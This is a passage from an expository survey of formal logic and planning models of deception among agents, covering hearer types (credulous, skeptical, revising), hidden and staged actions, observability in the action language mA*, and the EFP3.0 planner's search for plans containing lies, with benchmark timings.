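When the skeptical Ben has looked, he can also tell that Anna lied, since he believes that she believes tails. But the epistemic state cannot record that she lied, so if she next tells him something about which he has no opinion, he will accept it as readily as if she had never lied. Van Ditmarsch suggests adding a history of past actions to the model so that it can count an agent's lies.

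### The revising hearer

The film *The Invention of Lying*, which van Ditmarsch discusses, is set in a world where nobody has ever told a lie. The hero tells a bank clerk that he has $800 in his account, but her screen shows $300. She decides that the screen must be wrong, apologizes and pays him the $800. She avoids contradiction by giving up an old belief so that she can accept his statement.

To model her, we need to know what a hearer will believe when something contradicts her current beliefs, and arrows alone do not show this. In work published in 2006 and 2008, Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets added this information by having each agent rank, from most to least plausible, the worlds that the agent cannot rule out. An agent believes what is true in the most plausible of these worlds. Ben may now believe tails because T ranks above H, while H stays in the model as a less plausible alternative.

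Events have a ranking too. Write w ≤ v for "Ben finds w at least as plausible as v", < for "strictly more plausible" and ≈ for "equally plausible". The update pairs worlds with events as before and then ranks the pairs:

> (w, e) ≤ (v, f) exactly when e < f, or e ≈ f and w ≤ v

The hearer ranks pairs of worlds and events by the plausibility of the event, and uses the old ranking of worlds only to break ties. Suppose Ben glimpsed tails and an outside voice then says "heads". Either the coin is tails and the voice is lying, (T, lie), or the coin is heads and the voice is telling the truth, (H, truth). Ben finds truth more plausible than a lie, so he ranks (H, truth) first and believes heads. Belardinelli and Zhang treat Alice's door in the same way. She swaps the order of her two worlds but keeps both.

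When Anna is the speaker, Ben can rank three events by plausibility, with honesty first, bluffing second and lying last. Suppose he has glimpsed tails and thinks Anna has probably looked. He starts with four worlds, two in which she has looked (T and H) and two in which she has not (T′ and H′). In each world, her "heads" can be read in only one way.

| World | Coin | Anna has looked | Ben's rank before | What "heads" would be | Ben's rank after |
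|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (actual) | tails | yes | 1 | a lie | 4 |
| T′ | tails | no | 2 | a bluff | 2 |
| H | heads | yes | 3 | honest | 1 |
| H′ | heads | no | 4 | a bluff | 3 |

Ben started with a true belief but now believes heads, so Anna has reached her goal. The actual world has dropped from first place to last.

The rest of the ranking determines what Ben will think if he finds out. Suppose someone opens the box and shows him the coin. This rules out H and H′, and T′ ranks higher of the two remaining worlds, so he concludes that Anna had not looked and was only guessing. He will conclude that she lied only if he also learns that she had looked. A hearer with this ranking therefore believes that a speaker lied only after ruling out the innocent explanations.

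Belardinelli and Zhang argue that rankings cannot capture every change of mind. If Bob says only that Alice's door *might* be open, she should stop believing that it is locked without coming to believe anything new about the facts. They show that, in a precise sense, plausibility models cannot produce this change. They therefore return to ordinary arrows and add a rule for hedged announcements. If the hearer believes φ, the announcement that φ might be false gives her new arrows to worlds where φ is false. Otherwise, nothing changes.

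That rule would let a deceiver persuade a skeptical hearer with two statements. Ben has seen tails and would reject a plain "heads". But if a voice first says that the coin might not be tails, he gains an arrow to H, which means he now considers heads possible, so he accepts Anna's "heads" when she says it. The plan works only if Ben accepts the first statement. Hearers in Belardinelli and Zhang's model always accept statements of this kind.

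### Lie, bluff or mistake

Suppose again that Ben has seen tails and is certain of it, but the light was poor when Anna looked. Besides T, he considers possible a world M in which Anna misread tails as heads. She says "heads". The plain announcement rule causes no collapse here, because in M she believes what she says. Ben drops his arrow to T, keeps the one to M, and concludes that she is mistaken. Her lie doesn't change his mind about the coin, but it makes him falsely believe that she believes the coin landed heads (B_b B_a h), so he doesn't realize that she lied.

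A skeptical Ben who applies only the first test would instead ignore the announcement, because he is certain that the coin is not heads, and keep his arrows to both T and M. He would know that the statement is false but could not tell whether it was a lie.

Ben can classify her statement, like any statement he believes is false, only by what he already believed about her beliefs. If he thought she had no opinion, for example, he will take the statement for a bluff. If he did not know what she believed, he needs other evidence, such as how good a view of the coin she had.

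A statement about the speaker's own beliefs is easier to judge. In KD45, agents are never wrong about their own beliefs, so if Anna says "I believe it's heads" and Ben knows she doesn't, she cannot be making an honest mistake. Real people, however, can be wrong about what they believe. Belardinelli and Zhang describe an employer who professes to believe in gender equality but consistently favors one gender in hiring. On one reading, he believes that candidates of that gender are better qualified, but falsely believes that he doesn't believe this. Neither KD45 nor a plausibility model can represent this mistake, so a hearer who reasoned with either would have to call him a liar.

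### Catching a lie that contradicts nothing

Some lies fit everything the hearer believes about the facts, so neither skeptical test detects them. He can still catch such a lie if he knows how the speakers behave. Rose (1985) devised a variant of the Wise Man Problem, a logic puzzle, to show this in *Toward a Unified Model of Deception*.

In the original problem, a king paints a white dot on the forehead of each of three advisors. Each sees the others' dots but not his own. The king says that there is at least one white dot and asks each man in turn what color his own is. The first two each say they do not know. The third then works out that his is white. If it were black, the second would have known that his own was white, because if both were black, the first would have known that his was white.

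In the Wise-Yet-Deceitful Man Problem, the king replaces the first two advisors with deceivers and repaints the dots white, black and white. He warns the third man, who dismisses the warning because nobody has ever lied before the king. The first man says "white" and the second says "black". The third reasons that the first could have known his color only by seeing two black dots, so the third man's own dot must be black. The second man's answer seems to confirm this. The third man wrongly says "black", and the king banishes him.

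Rose solves this by giving the third man a model of each speaker that covers how honest he is and how far he trusts others. The first man may or may not lie, and expects the same of everyone else. The second always lies and always believes what others say. Everybody knows this about both of them. The third man can then reason as follows.

1. Either the first man was honest and my dot is black, or he lied and my dot is white. He could not have been honest if my dot were white, because he would have had no way to know his color. If my dot were black, he would have seen two black dots, so "white" would have been the truth.
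2. Suppose he was honest and my dot is black. The second man, who believes everyone, would have concluded that his own dot was black.
3. The second man always lies, so he would then have said anything except "black".
4. He said "black". So the first man lied, and my dot is white.

This argument depends on the second man's gullibility as much as his dishonesty, because he must accept a claim that he has reason to think is impossible. He can see the white dot on the third man, so in a possible-worlds model he would be certain that the first man could not know his own color. Believing the first man would then leave him with no worlds he considers possible. Rose instead uses the computer scientist Kurt Konolige's deduction model, in which an agent's beliefs are sentences derived by explicit rules. In this model, the second man learns nothing from the first man's answer, concludes that he does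 not know his own color, and then lies about that.

### How planning languages fix the hearer's response

A planner must predict the effect of every statement it considers, so its input language has to specify how hearers respond. *Multi-agent Epistemic Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs, Trust and Lies* (Fabiano and Dovier, 2021) offers a choice of attitudes for hearers. Their effects when Anna announces "heads" are as follows.

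| Attitude | Effect of "heads" on the hearer |
|---|---|
| trustful | believes heads, and that Anna believes heads |
| mistrustful | believes tails, and that Anna believes tails |
| stubborn | keeps his earlier opinion, or his lack of one |
| impassive | notices the announcement but not which side she named, and keeps his view of the coin |
| doubtful | notices the announcement but not which side she named, and becomes undecided |

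An agent who does not notice the announcement is "oblivious", and his beliefs stay the same. The speaker counts as stubborn towards her own words, so lying does not change her beliefs about the coin.

A trustful hearer cannot lose all his arrows, because the update deletes none of them. It changes the coin to heads in a copy of every world he considers possible. If Ben has seen tails and considers only T possible, he now considers only a copy of T in which the coin shows heads. He changes his mind without a ranking, but the update changes only the announced proposition, so his other beliefs may no longer fit it. Suppose Ben has bet on tails, and the model has a separate proposition for "Ben has won". After the update he believes that the coin shows heads and still believes that he has won.

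In the supplement to the paper, an agent who has placed a coin tails up in a box shouts "heads" to a mixed audience. The trustful hearer comes to believe the coin is heads up, while the mistrustful hearer correctly concludes that it is tails up. When the agent truthfully shouts "tails", the trustful hearer is right and the mistrustful one wrongly believes the coin is heads up. To deceive a mistrustful hearer, the agent should therefore tell the truth.

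Pham and colleagues, whose planner EFP3.0 can include lies in its plans, build the same rule into the language for every hearer. A hearer believes an announcement only if he is uncertain about it and cannot tell that it is untruthful. These two requirements correspond to the two tests for a skeptical hearer. They enforce the requirements by putting conditions on the arrows between events. When Anna lies, Ben has an arrow to the event in which her statement is true only if he does not already believe it false. If he believes it false, or believes that she does, he has an arrow to the event in which it is false.

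Under this rule, a hearer who is certain of something keeps believing it whatever anyone announces, even if he is wrong. This favors whoever speaks first. If Anna tells Ben "heads" while he is undecided, he believes her, and a truthful witness who later says "tails" will not change his mind. If the witness speaks first, Anna's lie has no effect.

### What the revision postulates leave open

Several revision rules exist, so a standard for judging them would help. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the AGM postulates, conditions that any rational revision by a single agent should satisfy. For example, the agent must accept the new belief and must end up consistent unless the new belief is itself contradictory. Thielscher and Son adapted the postulates to epistemic states with many agents. They split the consistency condition in two. The agent who revises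 must have consistent beliefs afterwards, and no other agent's beliefs may become inconsistent as a result.

Thielscher and Son then tested particular operators. The simplest, full-meet revision, adds the new belief if it is consistent with the old ones. Otherwise, it first discards everything that anyone believes about the facts. This operator satisfies all the adapted AGM postulates. But suppose both agents have seen that the coin shows tails, and Ben accepts Anna's lie that it shows heads. Anna then forgets that the coin shows tails, and Ben believes that she has no opinion about it. They call the operator drastic and consider it too strong for practical use.

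Full-meet revision also fails one of the conditions for repeated revision, which is that if a second message contradicts the first, the result should be the same as if only the second had arrived. Suppose Ben believes the coin landed tails, accepts the lie "heads", and then hears the truth, that it landed tails. His beliefs should be the same as before the lie. Instead, the lie erases everyone's other beliefs, and the correction restores only the belief in tails.

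Another of their operators satisfies every postulate, including those for repeated revision, provided that the single-agent rule inside it does. Like the trustful update, it rewrites the worlds the hearer considers possible, but it can also apply inference rules, such as "if heads, then Ben has lost", so that connected facts change together. However, if we work through its definition for the case where Ben has seen tails and then revises to heads, we find that he believes heads but also believes that both he and Anna still believe tails. This violates no postulate, because the postulates cover only beliefs about facts, not beliefs about beliefs.

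Thielscher and Son leave postulates for higher-order beliefs to future work. Planned deception depends on these beliefs, since Ben accepts Anna's word only if he believes that she knows the truth. The relation between belief revision and announcements is also unsettled. Most existing treatments restrict the announcements they allow, and researchers hardly understand how the treatments relate to one another. Thielscher and Son also plan a detailed comparison with plausibility models, which, unlike their own approach, give each agent a policy for revision from the start.

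*Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025) separates what an agent trusts from what it should believe on that basis. In this logic, trusted data can conflict with what the agent observes and make its beliefs inconsistent. The agent must then change what it trusts, but how it should do so is outside the paper's scope.

### What the deceiver must know about the hearer

What type of hearer Ben is matters less to Anna if he has no opinion about the coin. The table gives his belief about the coin after she says "heads", assuming he believes she knows which side is up.

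| Type of hearer | Ben was undecided | Ben had seen tails |
|---|---|---|
| credulous | heads | everything |
| skeptical | heads | tails |
| revising | heads | heads |
| stubborn | undecided | tails |
| mistrustful | tails | tails |

The first three types respond identically in the middle column, so if Anna is sure that Ben is undecided and does not distrust her, she need not know which of the three he is. If he may already have looked, she does need to know, because only the revising hearer would then believe the lie, and only if he ranks her honesty above the alternatives and has not ruled out H altogether. A careful planner would count the lie as a solution only if it worked for every type that Anna considers possible, and would otherwise look for a plan in which she speaks before Ben looks.

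Different wrong guesses about Ben have different consequences for Anna. If she takes a skeptical Ben for a revising one, her lie fails and he knows that she lied. If she takes a revising Ben for a skeptical one, she doesn't tell a lie that would have worked. If she takes a mistrustful Ben for a trustful one, saying "heads" leads him to the truth. In that case, if he was undecided beforehand, she would have done better to say nothing.

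A hearer may also ask why the speaker has chosen to contradict herself. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026) analyses a story in which a banker wants a businessman to believe that a firm is solid. The banker deliberately makes statements that clash with the image the bank has projected so far, expecting the businessman to trust them because they clash. A businessman who does not think strategically trusts them for that reason and concludes that the firm is solid. A strategic one considers how much time, effort and reputation the banker gave up to stage the contradiction, infers that the banker must have a great deal at stake in being believed, and concludes that the firm is not solid.

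## How hidden and half-seen actions create false beliefs

A lie works only on a target who gives some weight to what the speaker says. Anna does not need Ben's trust if she changes the coin instead of talking about it. Suppose the coin is heads up and both of them have seen it. After Ben leaves the room, Anna turns the coin over. Ben still believes it is heads up, so Anna's goal, ¬h ∧ B_b h, is now true.

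The Sally-Ann test has the same plot: Ann moves a marble from the basket to the box while Sally is away. In Bolander and Andersen's 2011 model, Sally just doesn't know where the marble is. In *Seeing is Believing* (Bolander 2014, extended into a book chapter in 2018), she falsely believes it is still in the basket, which is the belief the test is about.

### An event that the target takes for nothing

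An event that changes facts has an effect as well as a precondition. Product update must then apply this effect, so in the pair (w, e), each proposition keeps its value from w unless the effect of e changes it.

The model of Anna's secret move has two events, neither with a precondition. The actual event, "turn", turns the coin over, and "nothing" leaves everything unchanged. Anna's arrows lead from each event to itself. Ben's lead from both events to "nothing", because he is away and suspects nothing.

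Before the move there is one world, H, with an arrow to itself for each agent. It pairs with both events:

- (H, turn), the new actual world, where the coin lies tails up;
- (H, nothing), where it still lies heads up.

Anna has an arrow from each pair to itself. Ben has an arrow from (H, turn) to (H, nothing), because he had one from H to H and has one from "turn" to "nothing". He also has an arrow from (H, nothing) to itself. He therefore believes the coin shows heads and believes that Anna thinks so too, while Anna believes that he is mistaken.

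If we rename the two pairs T and H, this is the same state, with the same arrows, that Anna's lie produced in the coin room. But the two methods require different things of Ben. The lie changed his belief, so he had to believe that Anna knew the truth. Secretly turning the coin makes his existing belief false, so he must already have a true belief about the coin. If he is undecided, he stays undecided no matter how often she turns it.

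Ben must also not suspect that Anna touched the coin. If he thinks she may have, his arrows lead from each event to both events. After the update he considers both pairs possible and has no belief about the coin. Anna has then removed his true belief without giving him a false one, as happened to Sally in the 2011 model.

Bolander suggests that Ann could plan her deception by asking Sally to go outside and then moving the marble. The goal in this example is only that Sally not know where the marble is, so it would be met even if Sally became suspicious. A planner with the goal ¬h ∧ B_b h (h is false but Ben believes it) would need Ben to suspect nothing.

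### Full observers, partial observers and oblivious agents

Bolander exposes a flaw in this model by shortening the story so that Sally stays in the room and watches Ann move the marble. Under the same event model, Sally still ends up believing that the marble is in the basket, because the model specifies that she notices nothing. A planner using this model would therefore not need to send her outside to deceive her. A designer could write a separate model for each combination of watchers, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents.

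The remedy is to record in the epistemic state who is watching, and to work out from this who notices each action. Baral, Gelfond and colleagues, in *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains*, do this in mA∗, a notation for describing actions from which a program can construct the event models itself. For each action, the designer writes down the conditions under which an agent notices it, such as "Ben observes the opening of the box if he is looking at it". Every agent then falls into one of three groups:

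- full observers, who see the action and its result;
- partial observers, who see that the action takes place but not its result;
- oblivious agents, who notice nothing.

Anna's look into the box illustrates all three. Its event model has the events "sees heads", with precondition h, "sees tails", with precondition ¬h, and "nothing", with no precondition. Suppose the coin lies tails up and neither agent has looked yet. Anna is a full observer of her own look, so her arrows lead from each event only to itself. Ben's arrows depend on what he notices.

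| Ben | His arrows from "sees tails" | His belief about the coin | His belief about Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| looks in with her (full observer) | to "sees tails" | tails | she believes tails |
| watches her from across the room (partial observer) | to "sees tails" and "sees heads" | none | she knows which side is up |
| is not watching (oblivious) | to "nothing" | none | she has no belief about it |

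The middle row produces the original coin room, where Ben saw Anna look but did not see the coin.

Baral and colleagues prove that, in general, after such an action the full observers commonly believe the result, and the partial observers commonly believe that the full observers know it. Oblivious agents believe exactly what they believed before, and the full observers' beliefs about them also stay the same. Anna can therefore predict Ben's mistake as well as cause it. Baral and colleagues point out that an agent can give others a false belief about a proposition just by secretly changing its truth value. As Ben's case showed, this works only if the others already have a true belief about it.

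mA∗ does not allow partial observers of actions that change the world. This causes a problem in an example from an earlier version of the language, by Baral, Gelfond and colleagues (2015). A blind agent and a sighted agent are in a room with a light switch, and only the sighted one counts as an observer when somebody flips it. The blind agent is treated as oblivious, so even if he flips the switch himself, he goes on believing that the light is as it was. He should be a partial observer, who knows that the light has changed but not whether it is now on.

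### Distracting Ben and looking in the box

The state records who is watching, so an action can change that record. In mA∗, distracting someone and signalling to them are ordinary actions that change where they are looking. The 2015 version describes an agent who pulls the fire alarm to draw a colleague away from a computer and read the files on it.

Anna can use a distraction to reach her earlier second-order goal, in which she believes tails and Ben believes that she has no belief either way:

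> B_a ¬h ∧ B_b(¬B_a h ∧ ¬B_a ¬h)

At the start, the box is open and both agents are watching it, but neither has looked inside. The coin is tails up in the actual world, T′, and heads up in the only other world, H′. Each agent has arrows from both worlds to both worlds. The plan has two steps.

1. Anna distracts Ben. Both now know that he is not watching the box, and nobody's beliefs about the coin change.
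2. Anna looks into the box. "Sees tails" pairs with T′, "sees heads" pairs with H′, and "nothing" pairs with both. The actual world is now (T′, sees tails).

Anna's only arrow from the actual world leads back to it, so she believes tails. Ben's arrows lead to (T′, nothing) and (H′, nothing). Anna is undecided in both, so he believes she does not know whether the coin shows heads or tails. We can ignore (H′, sees heads), because no chain of arrows leads there from the actual world. The plan has achieved its goal, and Ben's only mistake is about Anna. If she had not distracted him, he would have been a partial observer and known that she knew.

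In mA∗, the target of a distraction is a full observer of it. Ben therefore knows that he is not watching the box and that Anna knows this, yet he remains certain that nobody looks inside. A real person might wonder why the fire alarm went off. To represent that suspicion, the model must let Ben think he may have missed something. *Reasoning about Non-Deterministic Observability* (Pham, Son and Pontelli, 2023) extends mA∗ in this direction by allowing uncertainty about who notices an action.

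A deceiver can inform one agent and mislead another in the same plan. Baral and colleagues describe an agent, A, who distracts C, signals B to look at the box, opens it and peeks inside. B then believes that A knows which side of the coin is up, while C still believes that nobody does. The calculation starts with two worlds, and each of the four actions doubles the number, giving 32.

If Anna also wants to lie about the coin, distracting Ben works against her, because he must believe that she has looked. A plan that ends with a lie should instead make sure that he sees her look. In the five-step plan by Pham and colleagues, the two signals before the peek make sure that both targets see the liar look and are paying attention when the liar announces the wrong face.

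Even a truthful statement can leave someone who does not hear it with a false belief. In *Planning Over Multi-Agent Epistemic States*, Muise, Belle and colleagues use a domain called Grapevine, in which agents move between two rooms and share secrets with everyone in the same room. One possible goal is to give an agent a false belief about what another agent believes. If agent 1 tells agent 2 a secret while agent 3 is in the other room, agent 3 can go on believing that agent 2 does not know it.

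### Wrong beliefs about who was watching

Anna can also be wrong about where Ben is looking. Suppose again that the coin lies heads up, both have seen it, and Ben has left the room, but this time he watches through a window without Anna's knowledge. When she turns the coin over, Ben sees her do it and believes the coin is tails up, but Anna should believe that he still believes it is heads up. Bolander models a psychological test with this structure, in which John watches through a window as Mary moves a chocolate bar. A child taking the test must say where Mary believes that John believes the chocolate is.

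The original rules of mA∗ give the wrong answer in such cases. They check who notices the action only in the actual world, then apply the result in every world. Ben is a full observer in the actual world, so the rules treat him as one even in the world that Anna considers possible, where he is not watching. Anna then believes that Ben believes the coin shows tails, although she thinks he saw nothing. *Action Language mA∗ with Higher-Order Action Observability* (Buckingham, Scheutz and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the error with an example in which Sally secretly watches Ann.

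The same error occurs when an agent wrongly believes that someone *is* watching. In an example from *A New Semantics for Action Language mA∗* (Pham, Izmirlioglu and colleagues, 2023), B wrongly believes that C is looking at the box when A opens it. B should conclude that C knows the box is open, but under the original rules, B concludes that C believes it is still closed.

Bolander's edge-conditioned event models avoid the error. Each arrow between events carries a condition, and product update checks that condition separately in each world:

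An agent has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) exactly when it had an arrow from w to v and the condition on its arrow from e to f is true in w.

Let s mean "Ben can see the box". When Anna turns the coin, Ben's arrow from "turn" to itself has the condition s, and his arrow from "turn" to "nothing" has the condition ¬s. Anna's arrow from "turn" to itself and both agents' arrows from "nothing" to itself always apply.

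The window case starts with two worlds in which the coin lies heads up. Ben is watching in W, the actual world, but not in N. Anna believes he is not watching, so her arrows lead from both worlds to N. Ben's arrows lead from each world to itself. After Anna turns the coin, three worlds matter.

| World | Coin | Anna's arrow leads to | Ben's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (W, turn), actual | tails | (N, turn) | (W, turn) |
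| (N, turn) | tails | (N, turn) | (N, nothing) |
| (N, nothing) | heads | (N, nothing) | (N, nothing) |

Ben believes tails, because his arrow from the actual world leads back to it. Anna's arrow from the actual world leads to (N, turn), and Ben's arrow from there leads to (N, nothing), where the coin lies heads up, so she wrongly believes that he believes heads. Ben also knows that she believes this, so B_b B_a B_b h is true. If Anna planned only from what she considered possible, she would think her plan to give Ben a false belief had succeeded.

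Bolander proves that no ordinary event model with two events can produce the result of the chocolate test. The smallest that can has three events, and its arrows encode who is wrong about whom, so its designer must work out the answer before writing the model. A general description of a world-changing action needs only two edge-conditioned events for any number of agents, whereas an ordinary event model would need 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 events for n agents, or 513 for ten.

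Pham, Izmirlioglu and colleagues rebuilt mA∗ on edge-conditioned models, and EFP3.0 also uses these models. Buckingham and colleagues correct the error with ordinary arrows. They copy the action's event for each combination of observers that occurs in some world. Each copy has its combination as part of its precondition. They leave open whether the resulting states always satisfy the KD45 conditions.

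Buckingham and colleagues also separate two mistakes an agent can make about another's beliefs. One is to credit someone with a false belief they do not have, as Anna does with Ben in the window case. The other is to think that someone does not know something when they do. Ben makes this mistake after Anna distracts him. In the researchers' own example, an eavesdropper has secretly installed a device on someone's phone, and the person who takes a call believes that the eavesdropper has not learned what the caller said.

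A deceiver can exploit another agent's mistake about who is watching, even if she did not cause it. In the example by Pham, Izmirlioglu and colleagues, A wants B to believe that C knows A has looked at the coin. B already believes, wrongly, that C is watching, so A only has to open the box and peek inside. B then concludes that C knows A has looked, although C has noticed nothing.

### Staging an action

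Anna can also deceive Ben by faking an action while he watches. Suppose both have seen that the coin lies tails up. Anna then reaches into the box and pretends to turn it over. Magicians do something similar in the French Drop, when they pretend to pass a coin from one hand to the other but keep it in the first hand.

The event model has two events, "turn" and "pretend", and "pretend" has no effect. The actual event is "pretend", but Ben's arrow from it leads to "turn", so he thinks Anna has turned the coin when she has left it as it was. After the update, the coin lies tails up in the actual world, (T, pretend), and heads up in the only world Ben considers possible, (T, turn). In the secret move, by contrast, Anna turned the coin and Ben thought nothing had happened.

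This can work even on a skeptical Ben, who would ignore the statement "heads" because he has seen tails. The pretence doesn't contradict his belief that the coin *was* tails up, so he can keep that belief and conclude that Anna has since turned the coin.

General event models can represent the pretence directly, but mA∗ cannot, because in mA∗ anyone who notices an action knows which action it is. Anna can achieve the same result in mA∗ with two actions. Suppose a lever turns the coin over only if a rod connects them. Anna secretly disconnects the rod, then pulls the lever in front of Ben. In mA∗, an observer who believes that the condition for an effect is true also believes that the effect occurs. Ben still believes that the rod is connected, so he concludes that the coin now lies heads up.

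The secret move, the distraction followed by a secret move, and the pretence all lead to the same beliefs about the coin, if we ignore the lever and the record of where Ben is looking. The final epistemic state therefore does not show which method Anna used, but the plan does, because it lists her actions and the event models specify what Ben took each one to be. Neither the state nor the plan shows why she acted. For example, pulling a fire alarm to warn people can be the same action, with the same effects, as pulling it to distract someone.

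### Staying silent

Suppose Ben misread the coin before Anna did anything, so he believes it shows heads when it shows tails. Anna's goal already holds, so the planner returns an empty plan. The state can include Anna's knowledge of his mistake, but neither the state nor the plan shows whether she deliberately kept quiet or had no reason to speak. If Ben asks which side is up and Anna does not answer, a designer can model her silence as an event that Ben observes and interprets.

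A planner can also leave someone with a false belief when its goal doesn't mention that person's beliefs. Muise and colleagues describe Larry and Moe, who plan to work together on an assembly task. Larry starts early without Moe's knowledge, so his plan must include telling Moe how much is done. If the planner's goal covered only the physical assembly, and Larry could finish it without Moe's help, the planner would have no reason to have Larry tell Moe. Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, gave a humanoid robot a reasoning system that lets it work out what people believe and volunteer information they need. A deceiver could use the same reasoning to decide what not to tell someone.

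Silence works only until Ben finds out for himself. The 2015 version of Baral and colleagues' language excludes cases in which an agent discovers a mistake by looking. In mA∗, an agent who looks and finds that he was wrong loses all his old arrows from the actual world and gets a single arrow from that world to itself. Ben then considers only the actual world possible, which corrects his beliefs about every fact, not just the coin. A planner using this rule would overestimate how much Ben learns from one look into the box, and might reject a plan in which he discovers one false belief but keeps another.

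## How planners search for a plan that contains a lie

Product update predicts how one action will affect everyone's beliefs. To choose the actions, a planner applies the available ones to the initial epistemic state in different orders until it reaches a state where the goal formula is true. EFP3.0, the planner built by Pham and colleagues, searches this way.

### The search loop

EFP3.0 goes through the following steps.

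1. Read the task and build the initial epistemic state.
2. Put that state in a queue, together with an empty plan.
3. Take the first entry from the queue. If the goal formula is true in its state, return its plan.
4. Otherwise, apply every executable action to the state by product update. Put each new state in the queue with the plan that led to it, and go back to step 3.
5. If the queue is ever empty, report failure.

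The first step is harder than in classical planning because a description such as "nobody knows which side is up" fits infinitely many epistemic states. The designer therefore has to describe the start in a restricted form that fits only finitely many. This form comes from S5, the logic of knowledge, in which nobody has a false belief, so actions in the plan must create every false belief in the goal. If the description still fits several states, the queue entry holds all of them, and a plan is a solution only if it works in each.

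Pham and colleagues built two versions, which differ in how they order the queue. The breadth-first version tries all plans of one action, then all plans of two actions, and so on, so the first solution it finds is as short as possible. The other version uses a heuristic, a rule of thumb for guessing which states are closest to the goal. It splits the goal into subgoals, counts how many of them are true in each state, and tries the states with the highest count first.

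The planner finds lies the same way it finds any other useful action, because its list of actions has no separate action for lying. The list contains "Anna announces heads" and "Anna announces tails", and the planner checks what Anna believes in the actual world before it applies either. If she believes the opposite of the statement, the planner uses the event model for a lying announcement. If she has no opinion, it uses the event model for a bluff, which Pham and colleagues call a misleading announcement.

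### The coin plan step by step

Pham and colleagues' task with the locked box has three agents, so let Carl (c) join Ben and Anna, who has the key. The coin lies tails up, and at the start only Anna is watching the box. Her goal has three subgoals:

> B_a ¬h ∧ B_b h ∧ B_c h

| Action | What changes | Subgoals met |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | nobody has a belief about the coin | 0 |
| Anna signals Ben | Ben watches the box | 0 |
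| Anna signals Carl | Carl watches the box | 0 |
| Anna opens the box | the box is open | 0 |
| Anna peeks | she believes tails, and the others believe she knows which side is up | 1 |
| Anna announces "heads" | Ben and Carl believe heads | 3 |

The epistemic state grows as the plan proceeds. Each of the first four actions can double the number of worlds, as in Baral and colleagues' example, taking it from two to 32. The last action is the lie, and its event model has six events. A single world can satisfy the preconditions of at most four of them, so the lie can raise the number of worlds to 128.

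The planner chooses the word "heads" before Anna has looked, which it can do because the input specifies that the coin lies tails up. Anna does not know this when she begins. Without that line in the input, the first queue entry would hold one state for heads and one for tails, and announcing "heads" would be a lie in only one of them. Anna would need a plan with a branch, in which she peeks and then announces whichever side she did not see. EFP3.0 returns only fixed sequences of actions, so its plan is one that an all-knowing adviser could give Anna but that she could not have worked out herself.

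The planner also makes Ben easier to fool than he should be. In its event model for a lie, an undecided hearer who is paying attention rejects the statement only if he believes that the speaker believes the opposite. Suppose Anna peeks first and signals Ben afterwards, so he thinks she has not looked. Under van Ditmarsch's rule, her announcement would leave him with no worlds he considers possible. Under Pham and colleagues' definition, he believes her because he does not think she believes tails. The planner would therefore still accept the plan if the two signals came after the peek. A designer who wants Ben to ask how Anna could know would have to add that condition.

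### How long the search takes

Pham and colleagues ran their tests on a quad-core computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and limited each run to an hour. They adapted four sets of tasks so that the goals required false beliefs. The four were the coin task; Grapevine, the task about sharing secrets in separate rooms; Selective Communication, in which a statement also carries to neighbouring rooms; and Collaboration and Communication, in which agents look for boxes and tell each other where they are. The table gives some of the results in seconds.

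| Task with lies | Actions in shortest plan | Breadth-first | With subgoal heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, 3 agents | 4 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| | 5 | 4.52 | 1.00 |
| | 6 | 35.73 | 1.34 |
| Grapevine, 3 agents, 2 rooms | 2 | 4.15 | 1.28 |
| | 3 | 77.11 | 1.76 |
| | 4 | 2,012.80 | 3.41 |
| Grapevine, 4 agents, 2 rooms | 2 | 177.57 | 41.61 |
| Selective Communication, 9 agents, 11 rooms | 10 | 902.84 | 3.54 (plan of 13 actions) |
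| Selective Communication, 7 agents, 4 rooms | 7 | 9.54 | over an hour |
| Collaboration, 2 agents, 2 boxes, 3 rooms | 7 | 1,349.77 | over an hour |

In the coin tasks, adding one action to the plan made the breadth-first search take about eight times as long. In Grapevine with three agents, the first extra action multiplied the time by 19 and the next by 26. Grapevine has more sequences to try because it offers 42 actions, compared with 24 in the coin room. Adding a fourth agent raised the time for a two-step Grapevine plan from 4 seconds to almost 3 minutes, and the search could not find a three-step plan with four agents within the hour.

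The heuristic often avoided most of this computation, but its performance was erratic. Of the 31 tests with lying announcements that Pham and colleagues report the breadth-first version solved, the heuristic version ran out of time on nine. In the Collaboration task with two agents, two boxes and three rooms, it found a five-step plan in half a second but failed when the shortest plan had four, six or seven steps. It also timed out on both coin tasks whose goals involved false beliefs about other agents' beliefs, which the breadth-first version solved in 0.71 and 7.03 seconds. In Selective Communication with nine agents, four of its seven plans were longer than necessary.

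Pham and colleagues attribute these failures to the heuristic being inadmissible, meaning it can overestimate how far a state is from the goal. That explains the longer plans, but the timeouts have more to do with how little information the count gives. In the coin plan, the count stays at zero for the first three actions, so it doesn't distinguish a useful signal from a pointless one. It can also keep the search among states that meet several subgoals but make the last one hard to reach.

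Pham and colleagues also ran two older planners from the same family, EFP1.0 and EFP2.0, which solved none of the tasks with lies. This result doesn't measure their speed, because they were run with input languages in which lies had no defined meaning. On tasks without lies, EFP3.0's breadth-first search was often slower than the best version of EFP2.0. For example, it took 145 seconds to find a seven-step coin plan, compared with 4 seconds for EFP2.0.

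### Why no search method always works

If 24 actions are always executable, there are almost eight million sequences of five actions. The number of sequences grows just as fast in classical planning, but there are only finitely many classical states, so a planner that records which states it has visited will eventually run out of new ones and can then report that no plan exists.

There is no limit to the number of different epistemic states. The supplement to *Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs, Trust and Lies* proves that, under that paper's update rules, one action at most triples the number of worlds, so two worlds can become up to 486 after five actions. Many planners merge worlds that agree on all the facts and on everything that everyone believes. This still doesn't limit the number of different states, because two worlds can agree on everything up to fifth-order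 beliefs and differ at the sixth.

In 2011, Bolander and Andersen proved that the general problem is undecidable, which means that no program can determine for every epistemic planning task whether it has a solution. Their proof uses planning tasks that imitate Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine for every such machine whether it will ever stop.

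- Each world stands for one cell of the tape. Its propositions record the symbol in the cell, whether the machine is at that cell, and what internal state the machine is in.
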